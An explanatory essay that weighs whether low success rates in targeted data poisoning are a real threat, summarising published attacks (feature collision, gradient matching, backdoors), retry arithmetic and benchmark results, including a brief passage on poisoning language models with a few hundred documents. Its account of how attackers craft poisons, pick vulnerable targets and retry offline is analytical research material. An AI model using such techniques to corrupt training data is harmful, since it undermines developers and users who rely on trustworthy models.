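# Whether Small Attack Success Rates in Targeted Data Poisoning Are a Credible Threat

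## What targeted data poisoning is and what a success rate measures

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker alters a small part of a machine learning model's training data (the examples it learns from) so that the trained model gives an output the attacker chose on certain inputs and behaves normally on others. Most research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, but the same idea applies to spam filters, speech recognisers and language models. Published success rates range from about zero to nearly 100 per cent, and researchers disagree on how much the low ones matter.

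The attack is possible because developers rarely produce all their own training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that an outsider can put corrupted files on the web and wait for a scraping program to collect them, or send them directly to a system that learns from user submissions, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 28 organisations in which respondents feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

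*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants the system to pass one particular bag as safe. The attacker can change only a few of the training images, and changes them so slightly that a person checking the dataset would notice nothing odd. The developer trains the system, tests it as usual and deploys it. It works normally on other bags but passes the attacker's bag as safe.

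The picture of the bag is the target, "safe" is the poison class, and the developer is the victim. Researchers usually count an attack as successful only if the model assigns the poison class to the target. If the model labels the bag a bicycle, the attack has failed, even though the label is wrong. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both use this rule.

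The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes targeted poisoning from availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance. A victim can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring the model's ordinary accuracy, but targeted poisoning barely changes it.

### The terms of the attack

The poison budget is how much poisoned data the attacker can place. Researchers usually state it as a share of the training set, and 1 per cent is a common choice. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, that is 500 images. ImageNet has over a million, so even the 0.1 per cent that Geiping and colleagues used is more than a thousand. A budget should be stated as a count as well as a percentage, because the percentage alone can be misleading. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1 per cent and varied the size of the training set,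 the success of the attacks changed a good deal without any consistent trend.

An attacker who controlled the labels could add the picture of the bag to the training set with the label "safe", and a neural network would learn it, because it can memorise almost anything. Since that is so easy, researchers are interested in clean-label attacks, where the poisons keep their correct labels and the attacker changes them only slightly. Typically, no pixel value may change by more than 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Some attacks described as clean-label change the images far more than this. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a "clean" poison that began as a picture of a cat and ended up unrecognisable.

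A triggerless attack changes the output on an unmodified target. A backdoor attack trains the model to give the wrong output on any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd string of letters in a text. The backdoor attacker doesn't have to pick a target in advance, but has to get the trigger into the input once the model is in use. The smuggler in the luggage example could perhaps put a sticker on the bag, but an attacker can't add a trigger to an input that other people control.

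Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's model and training procedure. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't, and must craft the poisons on a surrogate model and hope they also work on the victim's. Papers use these labels loosely. Geiping and colleagues call their main setting grey-box because the attacker knows the network's architecture but not how training will go, while Xu and colleagues call theirs white-box. Yet in both sets of from-scratch experiments, the victim's model starts from fresh random weights that the attacker cannot predict.

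How the victim trains matters at least as much. Training from scratch starts from random weights and adjusts all of them on the partly poisoned data. In transfer learning, the victim takes a network already trained on other data and adapts it to a new task, often by freezing everything except the last layer. The frozen part is a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers that summarise its content. The last layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those numbers. An attacker who knows the frozen part knows most of the victim's model before training begins. In intermediate cases, the victim starts from pretrained weights but lets every layer change.

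### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Written as mathematics, the attacker's problem has two levels. Let $D_c$ be the clean data, $D_p$ the poisons, $x_t$ the target, $y_p$ the poison class and $w$ the weights of the network. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly a network with given weights fits given examples. The attacker then wants to solve

$$\min_{D_p}\ \ell\big((x_t, y_p);\, w^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\ \ell\big(D_c \cup D_p;\, w\big).$$

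The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which finds weights that fit the data, poisons included. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal, which is to choose poisons so that the trained weights assign $y_p$ to $x_t$. The target never appears in the training data, and the poisons influence its classification only through the weights.

Researchers have solved this problem more or less directly for simple models, such as support vector machines, but they cannot do so for deep networks. To improve a poison step by step, the attacker would need to know how a small change to one of its pixels alters the trained model's classification of the target. That effect depends on the whole of training, because each update of the weights depends on the one before. Calculating it exactly in the setting of Huang and colleagues would mean differentiating through roughly 100,000 updates, which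 takes an enormous amount of memory and computation and lets numerical errors accumulate.

The victim's training involves chance, in the initial weights and in the order of the data, so there is no single $w^*$ to aim at, and even an exact solution for one $w^*$ would not guarantee success. Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted against one surrogate network overfit to it and failed to steer freshly initialised ones. Their own method, MetaPoison, looks only two training updates ahead and averages the result over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. The attacker therefore needs a set of poisons that works across many possible training runs. It will usually work in some runs and not in others, which is one reason to speak of a success rate.

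Two other approximations have shaped the field more than any others, and both replace the two-level problem with something much easier to compute.

### Feature collision

The older one comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, a paper from the 2018 NeurIPS conference. The attacker takes an ordinary image $b$ from the poison class and looks for a poison

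$$p = \arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the feature extractor. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in the space of features. The second keeps it close to the original image in pixels, so that a person still sees, say, a frog and labels it as one, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. There is no training run anywhere in this formula, which is why it is cheap.

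In transfer learning with a frozen extractor, the network has to classify the poison as a frog because that is its label. The last layer therefore shifts its boundary to include the poison. Because the target sits next to the poison in feature space, this shift almost automatically puts the target on the wrong side too. Shafahi and colleagues measured the shift in a network that told dogs from fish, and found that adding a single poisoned image turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average.

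The collision works less well when the victim trains every layer, because it exploits a flaw in the extractor that further training repairs. As the early layers adjust, the poison moves back among the frogs in feature space and the target stays with its own class. Shafahi and colleagues got around this by using about 50 poisons instead of one and blending a faint copy of the target into each, but their victim still started from pretrained weights. Later variants surround the target with poisons in feature space, which makes the attack more reliable, but they still depend on a nearly fixed extractor. Geiping and colleagues report that such methods lose most of their effectiveness against deep networks trained from scratch.

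### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* exploits the gradient that the victim computes at each training update, which gives the direction to move the weights to reduce the loss on the current examples. If the training set contained the target with the wrong label, that example's gradient would keep pushing the weights towards the attacker's goal. A clean-label attacker cannot insert that example, but can try to craft correctly labelled poisons whose combined gradient points the same way.

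Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and $g_p$ the summed gradient of the poisons with their own correct labels. Geiping and colleagues minimise

$$B = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

while keeping every change to a poison within the pixel limit. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Only direction counts. The size of gradients varies so much over the course of training that matching it as well would be hopeless.

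A theorem supports this method by showing that if the two gradients stay aligned and the victim's steps are small enough, each step the victim takes to fit the training data also lowers the attacker's loss, and training ends at a stationary point of that loss. The result depends heavily on these conditions, and the attacker computes the alignment for only one set of weights, taken from a clean network, while the victim's training passes through many others. Even at a stationary point, the model may still give the target its correct label. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly empirical. In the poisoned network that Geiping and colleagues tracked, the alignment stayed positive throughout training, while in a clean network it was negative.

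This objective involves every layer of the network, not just the last, so it suits training from scratch far better than feature collision does. It still doesn't guarantee success in any single run.

### What 5 per cent can mean

An attack success rate of 5 per cent is a share of trials, so its meaning depends on what one trial was. At least three quite different situations can produce that number.

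In the first case, one poisoned training run in 20 succeeds, whichever target the attacker picks. With 100 targets and 20 training runs for each, about 100 of the 2,000 runs succeed, typically about one for each target. An attempt here means placing poisoned data once, followed by one training run of the victim's model. An attacker who makes one attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent, provided that the attempts are independent. Whether they are depends on what random choices differ between them.

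Now suppose instead that the attack always succeeds on one target in 20 and never succeeds on the other 19. The same experiment again gives 100 successes in 2,000 runs, but all of them fall on five of the 100 targets. Repeating a failed attack on the same target doesn't help in this case. A smuggler who doesn't know how their bag compares with others starts with a 5 per cent chance that it is one of the weak ones, and after 20 failed attempts with good poisons knows that it is not. A smuggler who has 100 bags and can tell which five are weak succeeds at the first attempt. The success rate here measures how common vulnerable targets are and does not reflect luck in training.

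To tell whether an attack works reliably on a few targets or occasionally on many, an experimenter has to retrain several times on the same target and report the results for each target. Many experimenters don't do this. Shafahi and colleagues ran their dog-and-fish attack 1,099 times with a different target each time, so their rate is the share of targets on which the attack succeeded. In their main experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues draw a new target, a new poison class and one of ten pretrained networks for every trial, which gives a fair average but doesn't separate the effects of the three. Geiping and colleagues take ten combinations of poisons and target, train eight new victim models on each, and average over all 80 models.

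That last design gives some indication of how much targets differ. In one configuration the average was 32.5 per cent, with a standard error (the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one) of about 12 points. If all 80 runs had shared the same chance of success, the standard error would have been about 5 points, so some targets were presumably much easier than others. Xu and colleagues measured this variation directly by running eight trials for each pairing of target and poison class. In their sample of aeroplane pictures, the attack succeeded in every trial for more than half of the pairings, but in fewer than 40 per cent of trials for about one in six. Real attacks therefore seem to lie somewhere between the two pure cases, and an average alone does not show where.

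Low rates are also hard to measure. For $N$ independent trials with an observed rate $\hat{p}$, the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/N}$, which is 2.2 percentage points for five successes in 100 trials. When there are fewer than five successes, Schwarzschild and colleagues cautiously replace $\hat{p}$ with one half in the formula, so four successes in 100 trials give a rate of 4 per cent with a standard error of 5 points.

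In the third situation, the poisoning has already worked, and the model in use misbehaves in one output out of 20. Work on language models usually measures success rates in this sense. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), the success rate is an average over one poisoned model's outputs on a set of test inputs meant to trigger the bad behaviour. If users send such a model 1,000 relevant queries, they can expect about 50 bad outputs, and at least one is almost certain if the outputs are largely independent of each other. A 5 per cent rate in this sense could be a serious fault in a system that writes code all day.

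But the figure assumes a poisoned model and leaves out how likely the attacker was to get one. If only one training run in 20 produced such a model, the number of bad outputs per 1,000 queries expected before training would drop from 50 to 2.5. Fendley and colleagues' formula also allows scores between 0 and 1 for each output, because goals like toxicity come in degrees, so an average of 0.05 might also come from a model whose outputs are all very slightly toxic.

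### What would make the threat credible

*Witches' Brew* concludes that data poisoning is "a credible threat", even for large-scale systems. The phrase has no agreed test, and people who argue over it often mean different things. A workable definition needs five parts, and the success rate contributes only to the first.

That first part is the attacker's chance of success over a whole campaign. It depends on which of the three situations above applies, how many attempts the attacker gets and how many targets would do. The campaign also takes computing and labour, and the attacker risks getting caught. The poisons have to reach this victim's training set and survive any filtering, and the deployed model has to receive the target as input later on. The harm from a success matters too, and it may be great even if the attacker gains very little. Finally, the attacker may have better ways of getting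 the same result.

Some invented figures illustrate how these interact. If getting the bag through is worth 1,000,000 dollars to the smuggler, and a poisoning campaign costs 10,000 dollars and works 5 per cent of the time, the expected profit is 40,000 dollars, so a low success rate does not make the attack pointless. If the campaign costs 60,000 dollars instead, the smuggler loses money on average. Even at the original cost, a sensible smuggler would choose bribery over poisoning if bribing a member of staff cost 100,000 dollars and worked half the time, because the expected profit would be 400,000 dollars.

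An attacker cannot always add a trigger or tamper with the input at the last minute. Shafahi and colleagues describe a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can supply poisoned training data by sending emails to people inside an organisation.

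## The case that a low success rate is still dangerous

The success rate of a single attempt matters less than the number of attempts when an attacker can try repeatedly and against many targets. If the retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails fails with one batch of poisoned emails, the retailer can send another before the filter's next retraining. The competitor's customers also use many different filters, and the retailer profits from corrupting any of them.

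Huang and colleagues come closest in print to defending a low rate. They tested their poisons on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's images and keeps its methods hidden. The service trained 20 models on poisoned copies of CIFAR-10, two for each of ten target pictures of birds. With a poison budget of 0.5 per cent, or 250 images, the attack succeeded more than 15 per cent of the time, which they call "a credible threat to real-world systems". The estimate is rough, since 15 per cent of 20 models is only three. Geiping and colleagues ran a similar test with a poisoned copy of ImageNet, a single target and five training runs. The attack succeeded in one run, and in the other four the poison class was among the model's five most likely labels. But Geiping and colleagues base their own claim of a credible threat mainly on much higher rates, such as 80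 per cent against ImageNet models that they trained themselves.

Neither paper explains why a success rate of 15 or 20 per cent should cause concern, but one can argue that it should because the attacker needs only one success, so the defender has to stop every attempt. The attacker can choose the target, the poison class and the victim, and can craft the poisons again with new seeds. Developers also retrain their models, and poisons that failed in one training run may succeed in the next. Many developers train on the same public datasets, so one batch of poisons can amount to many attempts.

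### The arithmetic of trying again

Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and if attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

To reach a chance $q$ of at least one success, the attacker needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

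attempts. For small $p$ this is about $0.69/p$ attempts for an even chance and about $3/p$ for a 95 per cent chance.

| Success rate of one attempt | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Attempts to pass 50% | Attempts to pass 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 69 | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 14 | 59 |
| 8.5% | 59% | 8 | 34 |
| 15% | 80% | 5 | 19 |

An attack that works 8.5 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of working at least once in ten attempts, though it looks like a failure in a table of results. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 69 attempts still give the attacker a better than even chance of at least one success.

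The same arithmetic applies to imperfect defences. Suppose a filter catches nine in ten poisoned batches, at random. It cuts an attack's success rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so the attacker needs 598 attempts instead of 59 for a 95 per cent chance of success. The filter would probably stop an attacker limited to 20 attempts, but not one who can make thousands.

Failed attempts also tend to go unnoticed because targeted poisoning barely changes overall accuracy. A victim who monitors only accuracy therefore has no particular reason to clean the data before the next attempt.

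### Four kinds of retry

The formula treats all attempts alike, but an attacker can try again on the same victim, on other victims, on other targets, or offline before releasing anything. These kinds of retry differ considerably in the resources they require and in which attackers can use them.

Trying again on the same victim may take no effort, because poisons that stay in the dataset can work each time the victim retrains from fresh random weights. In Geiping and colleagues' small test on Google's service, the same poisons succeeded against the same target in one of five runs. The attacker can also add new poisons when the victim collects new data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that complete copies of the English Wikipedia, a common source of training text, are released twice a month. An attacker who poisoned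 every copy, against a victim who retrained on every copy, would get 24 attempts a year. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 71 per cent.

However, a success lasts only until the next retraining. If the attack on the luggage system works in March and the developer retrains the system in April, the smuggler has to travel in March and has to know that March is the right month. The formula counts a success in any month, even one when the smuggler doesn't travel with the bag.

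An attacker who doesn't mind whose model fails has a chance of success with every model trained on the poisoned data. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures, so a change to the pictures reaches everyone who downloads them afterwards. Carlini and colleagues monitored ten such datasets and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. If each download had led to one trained model with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing as the attacker wished, about eight models would have failed on average, and the chance of at least one failure would have been above 99.9 per cent.

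This overstates the danger somewhat. The downloads were spread over ten datasets, and many people who download a dataset never deploy a model trained on it. One of the ten, CC-3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, had at least 29 downloads a month, or 174 in six months. On the same assumptions, poisoning that dataset alone would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. That chance is still high, but it is of little use to the smuggler, who needs the attack to work on the model at one particular airport.

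An attacker may also move on to another target, or start with one that looks easy. Shafahi and colleagues did the latter in 2018 by picking targets that lay far from the other training images of their own class. The attack then succeeded 70 per cent of the time, which they give as 17 per cent higher than for targets picked at random. Xu and colleagues also found that the success rate for the same image could vary widely with the label the attacker wanted it to get.

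Some attackers can accept any wrong label. Huang and colleagues imagine people who submit altered photographs of themselves to a face recognition system so that it won't identify them later. These people don't care who the system takes them for. A simulation of this attack with pictures of birds and aeroplanes succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts on birds and 95 per cent of attempts on aeroplanes. However, the poisoned images made up 10 per cent of the training set, far more than most attackers could hope to place.

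Xu and colleagues draw a different lesson from the fact that some targets are easier than others. They argue that security guarantees concern the worst case, so an attack that works only on easy targets "does not reflect the real threat". That is right if the attacker needs one fixed target, which may well be a hard one. It is much less convincing if the attacker can choose, because the defender's worst case is then the easiest target. Their advice to find the most vulnerable inputs in advance and protect those first fits an attacker who can choose.

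Finally, the attacker can retry offline by crafting several sets of poisons and releasing only the most promising. Geiping and colleagues routinely do a mild version of this. They craft poisons from eight random starting points and keep the set whose gradient best matches the one they want, and they find that more restarts raise the success rate. Huang and colleagues suggest crafting on the strongest network architecture available. Their poisons made on ResNet20 worked more than 70 per cent of the time on other architectures, while those made on VGG13 did much worse against ResNet20. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) reports that success also rises with the number of times the attacker retrains the surrogate during crafting. The computation needed rises in proportion, though, and can become very large.

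The formula doesn't apply directly to offline retries, because fooling a surrogate gains the attacker nothing in itself. Offline work can raise $p$ for the attempt that counts, but by how much depends on why $p$ was low. Suppose one set of poisons in 20 works in nearly every training run and the other 19 never work, so the average success rate is about 5 per cent. An attacker who crafts 59 sets and tests each on surrogates has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and then needs to release only that set.

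If every poison set works in 5 per cent of training runs, testing can't find a better one, and the attacker's chance of success stays at 5 per cent. Testing also requires a surrogate that resembles the victim's model closely enough for the results to carry over. Where some sets work more often than others and the surrogate is close enough, offline retries are probably the most worrying kind, since the victim faces a single attempt with a high chance of success and sees none of the earlier failures.

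### Spam, phishing and password guessing

Low success rates are normal in other kinds of attack. A spammer may send a million messages to make a handful of sales. A phisher who sends a fake login page to everyone at a company needs only one employee to type in a password. Phishing is dangerous even though most recipients ignore it, and by the retry argument, poisoning is dangerous even if most attempts fail.

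An attacker who poisons a public dataset, hoping to catch some of the many developers who use it, is like a spammer. Both do the work once, reach many victims and don't need any particular one. But another poisoning attempt takes far more effort than another email, because the attacker has to get tens or hundreds of altered images into someone's training set and then wait, perhaps for months, for a training run. There are also far fewer developers training on a given dataset than people with an email address.

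Data poisoning resembles phishing in that the attacker needs only one success. A company with 1,000 careful employees and one careless one is still exposed, and so is a company with 1,000 models that resist a set of poisons and one that doesn't. But one stolen password may open the whole network, whereas one poisoned model misclassifies one target. A single success is therefore usually worth less to a poisoner than to a phisher, and justifies fewer attempts.

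The different kinds of retry correspond fairly closely to different kinds of password guessing. An attacker can try many passwords on one account, try one common password on many accounts, or steal a file of scrambled passwords and test guesses against it on their own computer, where no one can lock them out. The last resembles crafting poisons on surrogates, but a guess that matches the stolen file will open the account, whereas poisons that work on a surrogate may still fail against the victim.

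Each wrong password guess also rules out one candidate, so trying every candidate on a short list must eventually succeed. A failed poisoning attempt rules out very little, and the attacker may not even know it failed, since checking would require access to the deployed model.

### What authors mean by "practical"

Several papers on poisoning describe their attacks as practical, but this is generally not an endorsement of the argument from retries, because the word refers to other things.

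Guo and Liu, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2020), call an attack practical if the attacker doesn't know the victim's model or its training data, doesn't control the labels, and doesn't alter the target. They claimed that no existing method met all three conditions and proposed one that did, BlackCard. The attacker takes a public model for a similar task and trains it further with the target deliberately mislabelled, so that this private model makes the desired mistake. The attacker then alters an ordinary image of the poison class until the private model assigns it to that class because of features it shares with the target, not features of the class itself. A person still sees an ordinary image and labels it correctly, but a model trained on it should learn the same mistake.

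The reported success rates were above 98 per cent "under proper settings". With a single poison, the attack succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on five of six datasets, which covered handwritten digits, clothing, traffic signs and faces. On the sixth, CIFAR-10, it succeeded only 10.4 per cent of the time. With several poisons, it succeeded every time on all six datasets. On CIFAR-10, six poisons were enough to raise the victim model's confidence in the wrong label to 100 per cent.

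That last result also has implications for retries, although Guo and Liu don't discuss them. If the six poisons had been independent attempts, each with a 10.4 per cent chance, their combined chance of success would have been 48 per cent. They did far better because poisons in the same training run reinforce one another. An attacker who can place six poisons will therefore normally do better using them all at once than spreading them over six attempts. Retrying becomes attractive only when the attacker cannot place more poisons at one time, or when more poisons no longer help.

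The high rates also came from a test that favoured the attacker. The target in the main experiments was a picture of a plain black card, which belongs to none of the datasets' classes. The victim's model had learned no correct label for the card, so getting it to assign a chosen class was presumably easier than getting it to label a bird as a dog. The attack also worked poorly when the attacker used a public model that was much more accurate than the victim's. In the worst such pairing on CIFAR-10, the victim's model gave the wrong label a confidence of 0.15 per cent. Guo and Liu reply that victims tend to use the best model available, so an attacker can easily find a weaker one.

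The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) groups BlackCard with *Poison Frogs* and other feature collision attacks on models that victims fine-tune (train further from pretrained weights) rather than train from scratch. The BlackCard paper is best read as making a claim typical of its time, that an attacker with little knowledge could almost always succeed. It doesn't claim that occasional success is enough to make an attack dangerous.

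Huang and colleagues use "practical" to mean that the attack works on a commercial service whose inner workings are hidden. Carlini and colleagues use it to mean that an outsider can get altered data into the datasets that developers use, which most earlier papers assumed was possible. They estimate that controlling 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large datasets would cost 60 dollars. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of one of these datasets, which has about 400 million images. Replacing 1,000 images made the model misclassify the chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

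A small number of poisoned documents can also affect a language model more than their share of the training data would suggest. Britain's AI Security Institute describes experiments in which about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These were backdoor attacks, so the result doesn't carry over directly to unmodified targets. But if it holds more widely, attackers don't need more poisoned documents per attempt as models grow, which strengthens the retry argument.

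Schwarzschild and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that triggerless attacks are less of a practical threat in physical settings than earlier papers had suggested, because just mirroring the target image severely reduced the attacks' success.

### What the argument assumes

Everything in the table above depends on the attempts being independent. When some targets are more vulnerable than others, repeated attempts on one target add less than the formula predicts. Suppose that half of all targets are immune and that an attempt on any of the others works 10 per cent of the time. The average is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts a 95 per cent chance of success within 59 attempts. But an attacker who sticks to one randomly chosen target has a chance of just under 50 per cent, and further attempts cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

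This is a general result. Let $P$ be the success rate of a randomly drawn target and $p$ its average over all targets. For an attacker who keeps to one target,

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-P)^k\big] \le 1-(1-p)^k,$$

so differences between targets can only lower the chance below the one in the table. For someone who draws a new target each time, the formula holds as it stands.

Repeated attempts also have to be practical. Huang and colleagues needed about six hours on one graphics processor to craft 500 poisons, so crafting 69 new sets would take a little over two weeks on the same processor. Computing is therefore unlikely to stop a determined attacker, but getting 69 sets into training data unnoticed may be much harder. If each failed attempt had a 1 per cent chance of being discovered and ending the campaign, an attacker with a 1 per cent success rate would be about as likely to get caught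 as to succeed.

The attacker also needs to be free to choose where and when to attack, and the people with the strongest motives may have the least freedom. The retailer can profit from a corrupted filter at any of a hundred companies. A smuggler who must get one bag through one airport on one date gains nothing from corrupting a model elsewhere, and can try only as many times as the airport retrains its model before that date.

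## The case that reported success rates are too low or too inconsistent to matter

The chance that repeated attempts will eventually succeed depends on $p$, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and sceptics doubt the published values of $p$. They argue that researchers obtained the high values under conditions that favour the attacker, and that under realistic conditions the rates fall so far and vary so much that nobody can predict a real attacker's chance of success.

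This view began with Schwarzschild and colleagues, who rebuilt the original experiments for four well-known attacks as faithfully as they could, then changed one feature of the setup at a time. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, are triggerless. Convex polytope arranges several poisons in feature space so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. The other two, the clean-label and hidden-trigger attacks, are backdoor attacks. Each success rate is an average over about 100 trials, usually with randomly drawn targets and poison classes.

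In the attacks' original setups, feature collision succeeded in 92 per cent of trials, convex polytope in 88 per cent, the clean-label backdoor in 86 per cent and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 69 per cent.

### One change at a time

Those setups favoured the attacker in ways the success rates don't show. For feature collision, the victim was a variant of AlexNet, an old network design, that had already trained on CIFAR-10. It then trained for another 20 epochs (passes through the data) on the same images, with 50 poisons now among them. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that this attacker can tamper with the dataset only during the last few epochs, an odd power for a real attacker to have. The network was also weak, misclassifying about 26 per cent of test images before any poisoning.

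The two triggerless attacks fared as follows when one feature changed.

| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 88% |
| Pretraining with data augmentation and Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Pretraining with data augmentation and SGD | 51% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining on a separate dataset | 16% | 100% |
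| Victim's architecture different from the attacker's | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |

Data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly mirroring and cropping training images, makes networks more accurate. SGD and Adam are two algorithms for updating a network's weights. With both augmentation and SGD, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92 to 51 per cent, and that of convex polytope fell from 88 to 19 per cent (the paper's appendix gives 12).

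Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but their figures support this only for the convex polytope attack. The feature collision attack did slightly better against SGD than against Adam, a difference that could easily be chance. Data augmentation did reduce its success, perhaps because it produced a better network: the victim's accuracy on clean test images rose from 74 to 86 per cent.

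Feature collision almost stopped working against ResNet-18, a more modern and more widely used design. Convex polytope's success rate didn't change in that test because its original experiment already used ResNet-18. When the victim's architecture differed from the one the attacker used to craft the poisons, convex polytope's success rate fell to 16 per cent and the hidden-trigger backdoor's fell to 2 per cent.

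The last row matters most to an attacker like the smuggler. The airport's camera will not capture the bag exactly as it appears in the photograph used to craft the poison, and just mirroring the target cut feature collision's success rate to 7 per cent. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider mirroring a mild change, so they expect real differences in angle and lighting to do more harm. The test may be harsher than it looks, though, because the victim models in these original setups were trained without augmentation and so never learned to treat a picture and its mirror image alike.

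Some realistic changes helped the attacker. The convex polytope attack succeeded in every trial when the pretraining data came from a separate dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the training set while keeping the poison budget at 1 per cent. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100 per cent with five poisons among 500 images to 26 per cent with 500 poisons among 50,000, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6 to 92 per cent.

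These results are better evidence that success rates are unpredictable than that they are low. Unpredictability hinders attackers, who can't plan a campaign around a rate that might be 4 or 88 per cent, but it gives victims little reassurance because they don't know the rate either.

### Few trials and hand-picked classes

Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticise the statistics of earlier papers. The original feature collision and convex polytope papers generally used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, respectively, always on the same pretrained networks. The dog-and-fish test by Shafahi and colleagues was an exception, with 1,099 targets. The hidden-trigger paper reported ten trials on CIFAR-10. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten trials, 9 with 30 and 5 with 100, so ten trials can hardly distinguish an attack that works a third of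 the time from one that works two-thirds of the time.

Earlier researchers also chose the classes by hand. They tested feature collision mostly on getting aeroplanes misclassified as frogs, and convex polytope on getting frogs misclassified as ships. These choices don't seem to have inflated the results. In the new tests, feature collision succeeded 80 per cent of the time on its original pair and 92 per cent on random pairs. For convex polytope the figures were 83 and 88 per cent, a gap small enough to be chance. Hand-picking is still bad practice, because readers can't tell how well an attack works on other classes.

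### The benchmark

To compare attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that tests every attack on the same randomly chosen targets and limits changes to each pixel to at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. The victim models are trained with data augmentation and SGD.

In the transfer learning tests on CIFAR-10, the victim uses a frozen feature extractor trained on a different dataset and trains the last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisons. The black-box results are averages over two networks the attacker has not seen. In the from-scratch tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker crafts 500 poisons on ResNet-18 and places them among 50,000 images, and the victim trains ResNet-18 or one of two other architectures. The benchmark repeats these tests on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images. The from-scratch test there uses 250 poisons and a single architecture.

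The benchmark also covers two newer triggerless attacks that had appeared by then: gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of convex polytope. All figures below are percentages.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10, transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet, transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
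| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The from-scratch test on TinyImageNet had only 25 trials, so Bullseye Polytope's 44 per cent and gradient matching's 32 per cent represent 11 and eight successes, too small a gap to count as a real difference. The 2.67 per cent for the hidden-trigger backdoor looks like an error, because its rates on the three architectures were 0, 4 and 1 per cent, which average 1.67. In the CIFAR-10 transfer tests, the paper's appendix gives lower rates than its main text for four of the five attacks.

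Attacks that had succeeded 69 to 92 per cent of the time in their original setups succeeded at most 2.67 per cent of the time against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and no attack exceeded 10.5 per cent in a black-box transfer test. But Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time in the white-box test on TinyImageNet, and gradient matching succeeded in about a quarter of from-scratch runs on CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many methods "do not pose a practical threat" but that "some of the recent methods are cause for practitioner concern". The first finding concerns older attacks, so sceptics who cite it alone leave out the newer ones.

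### The errors a clean model makes anyway

Even without an attack, the victim's model will misclassify some images, and it will occasionally give the target the label the attacker wanted. A success rate should therefore be compared with a no-attack baseline, which is the share of trials in which a model trained on clean data would assign the poison class to the target. The benchmark results don't include this baseline, but it can be estimated from the accuracy of the clean networks.

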